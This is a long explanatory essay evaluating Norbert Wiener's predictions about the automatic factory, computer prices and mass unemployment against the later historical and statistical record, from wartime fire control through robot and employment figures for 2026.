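# Norbert Wiener's predictions about automation and computing, and how they held up

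## Norbert Wiener and his writings on machines and society

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1947 until his death he also wrote about how computers would affect factories, jobs, government and war, mostly for readers without a background in mathematics. When he began, only a few electronic computers existed, and their owners used them for calculation.

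Wiener's father, Leo, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, schooled him at home and enrolled him at Tufts College at eleven. The physicist Freeman Dyson writes in The New York Review of Books that Wiener had a mathematics degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. He joined MIT in 1919 and stayed there. Mathematicians remember him for "Wiener measure", a rigorous way of assigning probabilities to whole wandering paths, such as the track of a speck of dust jostled in water. He was just as happy among engineers and physiologists. He used to roam the campus talking at great length to whoever he ran into, and Dyson reports that colleagues who valued their time learned to hide from him.

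### The anti-aircraft predictor

The Second World War led Wiener to work on machines. In 1940 he recommended that computers work with digits rather than measured quantities, use electronic tubes instead of gears, count in base two, store their own data, and run from input to result without human intervention. Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he sent these recommendations to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, but they seemed too low a priority for anyone to start work on them. Later computers followed much the same design, though Wiener did not claim sole credit. He therefore had firsthand knowledge of the hardware when he wrote about automation, the use of machines to do work, including judging and correcting, that people did before.

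His main war work was on anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be. Extending the plane's course in a straight line works well enough until the first shell bursts and the pilot starts to zigzag. Wiener started from the fact that the pilot cannot zigzag freely. Too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane. The controls change the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. A pilot under fire also tends to fly the way he was trained. The plane's recent path therefore gives some information about where it will go next.

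With the engineer Julian Bigelow, Wiener turned this into a problem of minimising an error. If x(t) is the plane's position at time t and a is the shell's time of flight, the machine applies a fixed operation to the track up to time t to produce a guess, g, for x(t + a). Wiener wanted the operation, among those a physical device could carry out, that makes the average of (x(t + a) − g)² as small as possible. If the statistics of the track are known, the calculus of variations gives an explicit answer. Wiener was interested to find that the better a device did on smooth curves, the more easily a little roughness threw it into oscillation. The best predictor depends on the statistics of whatever one is predicting.

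Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor failed as a weapon. In Najafi and Galison's interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), the historian of science Peter Galison says that Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. The Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories that was available sooner. Dyson adds that neither system was accurate enough before 1944, when the proximity fuse let a shell explode near a plane without hitting it. Wiener conceded that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight. But over those couple of seconds the machine seemed to anticipate what a person was about to do, and both Wiener and the officials who saw it found this uncanny.

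### Feedback, and what cybernetics claimed

The predictor had to account for two people, the pilot and the gunner. To model them mathematically, Wiener had to describe how people correct their own movements. He and Bigelow decided that this depended mainly on feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one.

A ship's steering engine shows how this works. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener wrote of crossing the ocean in 1915 on an old liner whose emergency hand wheels would have taken ten men or more to hold in a storm. Normally one quartermaster steered the ship. When he turned his wheel, a light linkage moved a marker in the engine room to the position he wanted. A device measured the gap between the marker and the tiller and opened a steam valve. The steam drove the tiller toward the marker, and the valve closed as the gap narrowed. If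 friction held the tiller back, the valve let in more steam, so the rudder ended up about where the quartermaster wanted it whatever the load. But if the correction is too strong and comes too late, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the swings grow until the mechanism breaks down.

Wiener and Bigelow took this second possibility to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and asked whether there was any illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into an uncontrollable swing. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener considered this significant confirmation that the body controls at least some of its movements by feedback. It is decent evidence for an analogy, since the engineering theory pointed to a specific kind of breakdown that doctors already knew of.

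Wiener thought that giving an order to a machine was much like giving one to a person, because in both cases a command goes out and a signal of compliance comes back. When a quartermaster steers a ship, for example, very little energy passes from him to the rudder. He sends a message about where the tiller should be, and the correction depends on a second message about where it is. The theory of control was thus "a chapter in the theory of messages". The mathematics of the predictor, which guesses the rest of a message from its beginning and separates signal from noise, would serve for both theories.

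In the summer of 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named the field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman, from which English also gets "governor". John von Neumann (1949), reviewing *Cybernetics or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, described its subject as the way "purposive mechanisms", whether artificial or living, react to their surroundings. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had defined purposeful behavior as behavior that one may interpret as directed to a goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that on this definition a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve might have a purpose. Wiener and a colleague replied that they were willing to call even a loaded roulette wheel purposeful, though only passively, while a guided missile was actively purposeful. Their reply abandons much of the word's ordinary meaning, but the forecasts about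 factories need only the weaker claim that a machine can do the measuring and correcting that a worker does.

Wiener was much more careful about society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to focus on applying cybernetics to economic and social problems, but he declined. He argued that good statistics need long runs of data under constant conditions, and that combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process is of little use. By his own standards, therefore, his prediction theory could not have produced his forecasts about jobs and government. He based them on what the machines would be able to do and how he expected owners and officials to behave.

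### The refusal of military work

The atomic bombings of 1945 made Wiener unwilling to share work that could be used for weapons. When a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime papers, Wiener refused. He published his refusal in the January issue of the *Atlantic Monthly* as "A Scientist Rebels" (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, supplying scientific information was not necessarily an innocent act, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

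He admitted that the company could get the paper anyway with enough effort, so his protest was a formality. In *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, James Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honorable and of limited utility, which seems fair. By November 1947, when he signed the introduction to *Cybernetics* in Mexico City, Wiener had concluded that withholding the new techniques in general was hopeless and would leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". His popular writing follows from his view that a scientist could still stick to fields far from war and make sure that a large public understood what was coming.

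### The texts and their editions

The predictions are scattered over six texts:

- 1948: *Cybernetics*, a technical book with a non-technical introduction, in which Wiener describes the automatic factory, a plant where a computer reads sensors and directs machines with few or no production workers. He enlarged it in 1961 with chapters on learning machines and on brain waves. By then, he wrote in the new preface, the automata he had "barely forecast" had come into their own.
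- 1949: *The Machine Age*, an essay that *The New York Times* commissioned, sent back for rewriting and never printed. A researcher came across it in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the paper finally ran excerpts with an article by Markoff (2013), *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*.
- 1950: *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account of the same ideas without the mathematics, revised in 1954.
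- 1960: "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an article in *Science* based on a 1959 lecture, with his warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.
- February 1964: an interview with *U.S. News & World Report*.
- 1964: *God and Golem, Inc.*, his last book, on cybernetics, ethics and religion.

The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* is milder than the 1950 original, so it matters which one is quoted. The 1989 reissue reprints the 1954 text, and Terrell Bynum quotes only from that version in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, which credits Wiener with founding the field of computer ethics. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the reissue, compared the two editions. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings" and a warning about purely selfish exploitation of the new machines. In 1954 he organized it around the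 physicist Willard Gibbs and the idea that physics deals in probabilities rather than certainties. The 1954 edition omits most of the attack on America in the closing pages, including a passage that likened the FBI, as a political censor, to the Soviet secret police. It also omits long digressions on dwindling resources, a possible energy crisis, and traces of carcinogens in synthetic food.

Heims attributes this to the political climate. In the years of McCarthyism and the hearings that branded the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a security risk, a publisher might well have wanted a less political book. Wiener was busy with other work and paid the revision little attention, though Heims assumes that he agreed to the changes. Heims's explanation is plausible, but he offers no letter or contract to support it. At least one change was plainly Wiener's own. In the chapter on industry, he added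 that he had since attended two big meetings with business managers, had found many of them aware of the social dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950.

### Two industrial revolutions

Wiener based nearly all his forecasts about work on a comparison with the first industrial revolution. In *Cybernetics*, he wrote that it had devalued the human arm, because an American laborer with a pick and shovel could not compete with a steam shovel at any wage he could live on. He called the replacement of routine human judgment by machines the second industrial revolution, and expected it to devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first revolution, and he thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But he predicted that once it was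 complete, a person of average ability or below would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener blamed a good part of the misery of the early factories on the engineering of steam power. Early steam engines ran more cheaply when they were large, and they transmitted power through long lines of shafts and belts, so owners had to crowd many looms into one building around one engine. Small electric motors later removed this constraint, and he thought that if they had existed from the start, much spinning and weaving could have stayed in people's homes. Wiener ranked the vacuum tube, which lets a small voltage control a large current, with the electric motor in importance. A circuit can work out what should happen using almost no power, and amplifiers can then use its output to control something as heavy as a steel-rolling mill.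 Workers whose job is to watch a gauge and turn a valve then have to compete with such machines.

The comparison is weakest on what workers do next. People who could no longer sell their muscle could still sell their judgment. Wiener's bleak conclusion holds only if people who can no longer sell routine judgment have nothing else to sell, and we cannot tell from the history of the steam engine whether that is true.

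### Outcome, date and cause

A forecast like this should be judged on whether the predicted event happened, when it happened, and why. Timing was not Wiener's strength, since he regarded it as largely a matter of economics and said he was no expert there. If factory jobs disappear because the factories moved abroad, someone who predicted that computers would eliminate those jobs was right about the outcome but wrong about the cause.

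Many of his predictions are also conditional. In 1954 he predicted that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into their own, barring violent political change or another great war, and less than five years if a great war came. He meant a war with a major power like Russia, which the United States never fought, so the five-year figure can't be tested. In the best-known line of the 1949 essay that Markoff brought into print, Wiener foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factory owners combined the new machines with the existing way of valuing workers. He wrote such warnings to get people to change the condition, and where they did, the absence of the disaster doesn't count against him. But a condition can also excuse almost any failed forecast, so both the condition and the outcome need to be checked against the historical record.

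## The automatic factory

In chapter IX of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener designed an automatic factory in some detail and said roughly when to expect it. He recalled being convinced since 1940 that such a factory was on the horizon, and telling Vannevar Bush so. Efficiency experts such as Frederick Taylor had already broken factory work into timed sequences of small steps. A computer program is also a sequence of small steps, so Wiener thought that turning factory work into programs would be fiddly but not difficult in principle.

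### How the factory would work

The factory's instruments, which Wiener called sense organs, include photoelectric cells, thermometers, acidity meters, and gauges that measure the thickness of a moving sheet of paper. Instrument companies already sold these to plants with human operators, and the instruments could send readings electrically to a distant control room. A converter turns each reading into digits and passes it to a computer, which follows a program on tape. The tape may fix every order in advance, or the computer may rewrite it or make a new one based on what has happened on the factory floor.

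The computer sends orders to effectors, such as motors that turn valves, which act on the outside world. The sensors then report the results to the computer. This is the same feedback loop as in the ship's steering engine, on the scale of a whole plant. Wiener compared the factory to a complete animal, and an ordinary computer to an isolated brain that depended on people for all its experience.

The computer would also check quality. Inspectors normally pulled out a batch of parts and counted the bad ones. In sequential analysis, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, the inspector decides after each part whether to stop or look at another. Suppose a 1% defect rate is acceptable and 5% is not. The inspector starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 for each bad part (5% divided by 1%), and multiplies it by about 0.96 for each good part (95% divided by 99%). If she accepts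 a 5% risk of either kind of mistake, she stops the line when the score reaches 19 and approves the process when it falls to 1/19. She would stop the line if the first two parts were bad and approve the process if the first 72 were good. A clerk can follow this rule without understanding the logic behind it, and Wiener concluded that a computer could too. He also expected the computer to do most of the factory's bookkeeping.

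Wiener's main example was the car assembly line, because it employed more labor than any other part of a car factory. To drill or rivet a car frame, a machine has to find the right place on it. Wiener suggested leaving a few metal lugs on the frame and machining them smooth. A photoelectric device would use spots of paint to bring the tool close, and the tool would then press against the lugs, firmly but not hard enough to damage them. He thought any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways to do it. He also admitted that someone would still have to invent some effectors that worked more like a human hand guided by the eye, though he understated how big a gap this was.

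Wiener's estimate of ten to twenty years appears in both the 1950 and 1954 editions, so it could mean 1960 to 1970 or 1964 to 1974. He should be judged by the later window, since he had four years to revise the estimate and did not. He expected some industries to automate much faster than others. He wrote that machines that did roughly what he described were already common in canneries, steel-rolling mills, paper factories and oil-cracking plants, where material flows continuously.

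### Refineries and paper mills

Wiener was right about which industries would be automated first. In a refinery, for example, the material flows through pipes. Operators monitor the plant through temperatures, pressures and flows, and control it mostly by turning valves. A computer can therefore do the job with many sensors and no machinery for handling the material.

Other people had the same idea at about the same time. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, found a 1948 proposal in *Scientific American* to control industrial processes by digital computer. The first industrial system to do this started up in March 1959 at a Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Only five outputs operated valves directly, while the other nine adjusted the targets of conventional controllers, which still made the moment-to-moment corrections.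 The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* credits the system with more efficient operation and lower spending on catalyst. In November 1962 the British company ICI had a computer make the corrections as well, at a soda ash plant in Lancashire, where it read 224 measurements and ran 98 control loops. By 1965, according to Bennett, industry was using more than 1,000 digital computers for control.

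One of these early systems is linked to Wiener's war work. His mathematics for separating a signal from noise had been awkward to apply to systems with many interacting variables. Rudolf Kalman and Richard Bucy solved the problem in a different form, and engineers soon used their solution in factories. Bennett cites a paper machine that Karl Åström of IBM put under computer control in the early 1960s. Wiener himself had given the thickness of a sheet of paper as an example of something a factory should measure.

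The number of computers makes the forecast look better than it was. *Industrial Process Control* (1963), a trade paper, called the use of computer control "surprisingly restricted", even in the newest plants, and expected general acceptance to take many years. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalls how spooky it was to see the knobs in a mill's control room turn by themselves as an IBM 1800 changed the settings. But he often found people running the processes by hand, and the computer ended up doing little more than collecting data. Bennett explains that companies struggled to use computers to run a plant as profitably as possible during a startup or a disturbance, because their mathematical models of the plants were too inaccurate and they had trouble writing down what the computer should maximize.

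The automatic factory mostly had to wait for better hardware. According to *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995), engineers had largely worked out the concepts by the early 1950s but needed computers that were small, reliable and relatively cheap. Wiener had based his case on the vacuum tube. The wartime ENIAC computer had 18,000 tubes, and one failed every two days even with gentle handling. Petroleum processing companies also worried about fire. Transistor computers came on the market only in the late 1950s. Wiener was right that cheap electronic amplification would make automatic control a general technique, but he expected it to come from the vacuum tube rather than the transistor.

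### Machine tools and military money

Wiener based his faster timetable, under five years in case of a great war, on the history of radar. He thought automatic control was already as far along as radar had been in 1939, and radar took only about two years to become effective on the battlefield. A war with Russia would send factory workers into the infantry, and replacing them with machines could become a matter of national survival. The radio amateurs and physicists who had built radar were still available for the job. After such a war, the government would sell its surplus equipment to industry.

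Although the war never came, the arms race partly tests his idea that military need would speed up automation. The best example is numerical control, in which a machine tool cuts metal by following numbers on a tape. According to Today's Machining World (2011), a manufacturer named Parsons proposed such a machine in the late 1940s and persuaded the Air Force to pay for it. The project then moved to MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory. Parsons had wanted a machine that made cuts at a series of points. The MIT version also controlled the path between the points, so it could mill a smooth curved surface, but it cost a good deal more.

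The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is a history of industrial automation centered on numerical control. Noble traces the technical basis for automation to wartime work on electronics, servomechanisms and computers, and says the military remained the main customer for electronics after the war. He argues that the Air Force created the market for numerically controlled tools, rather than manufacturers trying to cut costs. He also argues that equally promising alternatives lost because they left control of production with skilled workers instead of managers and programmers.

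If Noble is right, Wiener correctly predicted who would fund automation but misjudged why factory owners would adopt it. Wiener expected them to buy whatever made a quick profit. In Noble's account, they also wanted power over the shop floor, and the military had made the expensive option available. It's hard to know whether the alternatives were as good, since nobody spent comparable money on them. But the Air Force's role is clear enough, and it came about without a labor shortage.

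Numerical control arrived about when Wiener said it would. According to Modern Machine Shop, a few numerically controlled machines aroused curiosity at the 1955 machine tool show, and by 1960 some people expected "a numerical control show". American Machinist called 1970 the year that "computer control arrives in force", and that year's big trade show had more than 50 such machines.

These machines were still some way from what Wiener had described. Grabbe (1957), in *Some Recent Developments in Digital Control Systems*, pointed out that they have no feedback loop that changes the incoming instructions. The motors keep the cutter on the path set by the tape. If the casting has a flaw or the cutter is worn, the machine carries on, so somebody has to notice the problem, as well as load the metal.

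### The assembly line

The car industry meant something different by automation. Hamilton (1997) traces the word to Del Harder, a car executive who coined it at General Motors or Ford sometime between 1936 and 1947. At Ford it meant equipment that moved parts in and out of machines and turned them over in between, in a timed sequence. Hamilton considers this closer to mechanization than to automation in the later sense. It was useful for making engine blocks but did little for the workers who assembled the cars.

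The industrial robot, a programmable arm that moves along at least three axes, looked like the missing effector. The first one, Unimate, began operating in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. Robots later took over much of the spot welding and painting in car factories. In all these jobs, a clamp or conveyor can present the part in the same position every time, so the robot can repeat a stored motion without vision. Wiener's lugs and paint spots rely on the same principle, that a machine needs little information about a workpiece that has been prepared carefully enough.

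This method stops working in assembly, because cables and rubber seals bend, and two rigid parts that differ from the drawing by a fraction of a millimeter can jam. A person will feel the jam and wiggle the parts until they fit. Wiener treated assembly as a problem of getting a tool to the right place. That is more or less true of riveting a frame, but a machine that can find a car door can't necessarily thread a wire through it. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel still considered the automatic factory unfinished in 1981, and in 2018 Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake."

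Automatic assembly does suit some products. In 2012 Markoff, the reporter who later brought Wiener's 1949 essay into print, visited a Philips factory at Drachten in the Netherlands that assembled electric shavers with 128 robot arms. Video cameras guided the arms, which worked three shifts a day, every day of the year. One arm bent connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. The factory had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand.

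Drachten is quite close to the factory in chapter IX, and it does the kind of work that Wiener most wanted to automate. But 2012 is nearly four decades after 1974. A shaver is small and mostly rigid, and a company can sell the same model in huge numbers. Philips ran both plants. An owner who can choose between 128 robots and several hundred low-paid workers may reasonably choose both, an outcome Wiener did not consider.

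Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China and about 6% (almost 38,500) in the United States. Of the 354,000 installed in China, the electronics industry took 96,400, and carmakers and the metal and machinery industry took almost 79,000 each, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

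Even so, people greatly outnumber robots in factories. In November 2026 the International Federation of Robotics put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest density, with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, or more than nine people per robot. A robot may do the work of several people, so these figures understate how much work robots do, but they show that even the most automated country is far from having factories with few or no production workers. Humanoid robots are unlikely to change that soon, since the federation does not expect their mass adoption as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

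### Factory jobs

Wiener's boldest claim about the automatic factory was that it would bring "an abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labor. He also predicted unemployment worse than in the 1930s, but his claim about factory labor could be true or false regardless of that prediction.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American manufacturers employed about 14 million people in 1950 and about 18.5 million in 1974, when Wiener's twenty years ended. The number peaked at around 19.5 million in 1979, fell to about 17 million in 2000, and dropped to about 11.5 million by early 2010. In 2026 it was roughly 12.5 million. Factory employment therefore grew by about a third during the period in which Wiener expected the new machines to become established, and the steepest fall came a generation later.

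A surge of imports from China and a severe recession caused much of that fairly abrupt fall, so it doesn't confirm Wiener's prediction. Many of the repetitive jobs lost in those ten years moved to places like Zhuhai rather than disappearing. Since then, American robot installations have been high and factory employment has been fairly stable.

These figures cover all factory employees, including engineers and managers, while Wiener was writing about people who do repetitive work. Some of those repetitive jobs did disappear. American factories make several times as much as they did in 1950 with fewer people, and manufacturing's share of non-farm jobs has fallen from almost a third to about 8%. A forecast of a slow decline over seventy years, with machines as one of several causes, would have been good. Wiener instead predicted that demand for repetitive factory labor would end abruptly and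 permanently, but in 2012 hundreds of people were still assembling shavers by hand in one Chinese plant.

### What the computers would cost

In 1954, Wiener gave cost estimates for readers who might have thought the automatic factory absurdly expensive. The largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he pointed out that nearly every one was a new model, so the buyer was mostly paying for design work. He doubted that the price would be higher than tens of thousands if a manufacturer made ten or twenty of one model. A smaller machine, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost "no more than a few thousand dollars" in moderate-scale production. He argued that this did not require a mass market for computers, because each computer contains the same few kinds of parts many times over, so a few dozen computers are enough for mass production of the parts.

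In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted that the price of a useful computer would fall about a hundredfold, and he explained why. In *Possible Minds*, Seth Lloyd (2019), who works on quantum computing at MIT, calls the book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He criticizes Wiener for missing the fall in computer prices, but this criticism doesn't match the text very well.

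If anything, Wiener expected the price of computers to fall faster than it did. Bennett gives the price of the PDP-1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1959, as $120,000. The company sold about fifty, so by Wiener's reckoning the price should have been in the tens of thousands. An advertisement in Computers and Automation (1964) offered the smaller PDP-5 for $27,000. The PDP-8 followed in 1965 at $18,000 and sold more than 50,000 units. That is far beyond moderate-scale production, but its original price was still several times what Wiener had in mind. Basic minicomputers fell to a few thousand dollars in the 1970s, around the end of his twenty years.

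Lloyd's case is stronger for the years that followed. Computer prices kept falling until a simple computer on a chip cost less than a cup of coffee, and Wiener did not predict this in chapter IX. He put one computer at the center of his factory because he assumed that a computer would always be a major purchase, whereas factories today have one in nearly every motor drive and sensor.

Wiener also underestimated the cost of programming. He thought writing the tape required a highly skilled specialist, but that a factory would do it more or less once and spread the cost over an enormous output. This works for a refinery that makes the same thing for decades, but much less well for a manufacturer that changes its products every year. In its 2026 outlook, the International Federation of Robotics still lists easier programming and installation among the things opening up automation to new customers,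 so the cost of both must have been keeping some of them out.

### The corner grocery and the corner garage

The cost of the computer matters most for the trades that Wiener thought automation would not reach. He did not expect machines that replace judgment to come into the corner grocery or garage, though he could easily imagine them at the wholesale grocer's and the car manufacturer's. He exempted a trade if the business was too small to afford the machine, or if the work was so varied that almost every job would need a new instruction tape.

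The first reason no longer applies, because chips are now so cheap that a corner shop can easily afford a till that reads barcodes, tracks stock and shows the owner what to reorder. The second reason has held up better, since a person still unpacks the boxes and fills the shelves. Wiener was right about the wholesaler. Businesses around the world bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics counts 117,000 of them in transport and logistics, more than in any other use.

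Wiener was more cautious about farming. He thought the weather, the variety of crops and the amount of ground to cover gave farm laborers some protection from the new machines, but that large farms were coming to depend on machinery for picking cotton and burning weeds. The protection proved weak, as American agricultural employment fell from about 7 million in 1950 to a little over 2 million in recent years. However, most of the fall came from tractors and mechanical harvesters driven by people. These belong to Wiener's first industrial revolution, which was still far from complete on farms when he was writing about the second.

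The corner garage is the oddest case, because computers have taken over much of the judgment in a trade where Wiener expected them to take over none, and have left the mechanic mostly manual work. A mechanic in 1954 listened to the engine and worked out what was wrong with it. A modern car has dozens of small computers that monitor the engine and record a fault code, which the mechanic reads with a scanner. He still replaces the part by hand, because every rusted bolt is different.

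## Mass unemployment

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener thought it "perfectly clear" that automation would cause unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s would "seem a pleasant joke". He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept the same terms.

More than seventy years later, American unemployment is 4%, so the prediction was wrong by a wide margin. But it rested on an assumption that was false in Wiener's time and that better machines could make true. Several economists have recently worked out what would follow if that happened.

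### The slave-labor argument

Wiener did not set his argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. A machine draws no wage. Its owner pays only to buy it, run it and repair it.
2. If a machine can do a worker's job, nobody will pay the worker more than the machine would cost. When a machine costs $6 an hour to own and run and does the work of three people, each of them can charge at most $2 an hour.
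3. Machines will become so cheap that this ceiling falls below what a person can live on.
4. Owners will install them quickly, in factories and offices alike, because owners buy whatever makes an immediate profit.
5. Millions of people will therefore have no work, and many industries will fail, possibly including the ones that bought the machines.

The first four steps are reasonable enough for the jobs that a machine can do. The fifth doesn't follow from them without the unstated premise that displaced workers can't earn a living at any other task.

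The comparison with slavery makes this premise easy to miss. An enslaved person could do nearly any work that a free person could, so a free laborer who lost one trade to slave labor might well lose the next one too. The machines of the 1950s could do far fewer kinds of work, so operators replaced by a refinery's computer could still take jobs it couldn't do, such as waiting tables.

In *Cybernetics*, where Wiener first made the argument, he wrote that "the key word of this statement is competition". He did not know whether handing menial work to "mechanical slaves" would be good for people, but he objected to judging the machines by the money they saved. His prediction therefore applies to people who have to sell their labor on the open market to live. Most American workers have had to do that ever since, so the forecast can't be defended by saying this condition wasn't met.

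Wiener also confused two predictions, that mass unemployment would be temporary and that it would be permanent. In 1954 he described the disaster as a "transitional period", after which the end of repetitive work might give people leisure. But in *Cybernetics* he had written that the average person would have nothing left to sell, and in the 1949 essay that Markoff quotes, he called the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". People in that position would not find other work, so their unemployment would not end as it can after a depression.

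The online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* calls his predictions naive and says he overlooked the forces that bring an economy back into balance. Some readers replied that he was imagining machines able to do any job an average person can do, in which case those forces would not help much. On their view, the prediction had not failed, because the machines had not arrived. This is a fair reading of the 1948 book, but the forecast was still wrong, since in 1954 Wiener gave the new tools ten to twenty years.

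### The employment record

The standard estimate is that about a quarter of the American labor force was out of work in 1933. The official figures start later, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1941 to date* gives an unemployment rate of 9.9% for 1941, when the Depression was nearly over. The annual average has not been that high in any year since the war.

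| Year | Unemployment rate | People with jobs (millions) | Share of population with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3% | 58.9 | 56.1% |
| 1958 | 6.8% | 63.0 | 55.4% |
| 1961 | 6.7% | 65.7 | 55.4% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 | 58.0% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 86.8 | 57.8% |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 99.5 | 57.8% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 136.9 | 64.4% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 139.1 | 58.5% |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 163.6 | 59.3% |

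The annual averages in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*, and the last row comes from the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). Between 1954 and 1974, the annual unemployment rate was highest in 1958, and the number of Americans with jobs grew by almost 27 million. The highest monthly rate since World War II, 14.8% in April 2020, was caused by the pandemic, and it had more than halved by December.

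A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell in November 2026 because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. The rate was also 4.0% in 2000, when a much larger share of the population had jobs, though much of the decline since then is due to baby boomers retiring. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job that month but were not looking for one or could not start. Counting them as unemployed raises the rate to about 7%, still far below the rates of the 1930s.

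For a few years Wiener seemed to be right. Unemployment rose to 6.8% in the recession of 1958, was 5.5% in each of the next two years, and rose again in 1961. Factories were producing more with fewer people, and according to an essay in *The American Interest*, machines looked like the obvious explanation. Wiener wrote in the August 1963 preface to his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become "a very vital difficulty of modern society". Unemployment averaged 5.7% in 1963, slightly more than in 1950.

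The evidence people had at the time was mostly anecdotal. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 Life magazine photograph of the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched paper tape, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. If each of the 180 Milwaukee-Matics in the country had replaced 18 people, they would have eliminated 3,240 jobs, at a time when about 4.1 million Americans were unemployed. Other machines displaced people too, but it would have taken a very large number of them to explain the slump.

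Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. Structuralists blamed automation, while expansionists blamed weak demand, meaning too little spending by households, businesses and the government to keep everyone employed. If machines had made the unemployed useless to employers, extra spending would have pushed up prices and left them without work. The expansionists were mostly right. After Congress cut taxes in 1964 and the government spent heavily on the Vietnam War, unemployment fell to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, even though companies went on installing machines. The draft took some young men off the job market, but the armed forces grew by less than a million between 1963 and 1969, while civilian employment grew by 10 million.

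### Why the jobs did not run out

The essay that calls Wiener naive borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Thirty workers make hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so twenty workers make ten hot dogs and the other ten make ten buns. Then a machine halves the labor needed for a hot dog. Ten workers can now make the ten hot dogs, and Wiener would expect the other ten to be out of work. But if five of them make more hot dogs and five make buns, all thirty have jobs and they produce fifteen of each.

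This assumes that people want fifteen hot dogs, and whether they do depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e. Suppose productivity doubles, so that each unit of a product takes half as much labor. If labor is the only cost and competition forces the owner to pass on the saving, the price halves as well, and buyers take 2^e times as much. Employment is the quantity sold multiplied by the labor in each unit, so it changes by a factor of

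2^e × ½ = 2^(e − 1).

The same machine can create jobs in one industry and destroy them in another, depending on each industry's elasticity. An industry with 1,000 workers will end up with about 1,414 if its elasticity is 1.5, and about 707 if it is 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the number of workers stays the same.

The formula is somewhat too favorable to automation, because labor is never the only cost. If labor is half the cost, doubling its productivity lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 54% and the industry's employment falls by 23%, although its suppliers have 54% more orders to fill. If the owner instead keeps the whole saving as profit, as Wiener expected, the price doesn't change and half the workers lose their jobs. The owner will still spend or invest that profit, which employs other people.

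James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) found that employment in the American cotton, steel and car industries rose along with productivity for decades, and later fell. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes and bought many more as prices dropped. Once they had enough clothes, further price cuts made less difference. Farming had reached this second phase by Wiener's day, since people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

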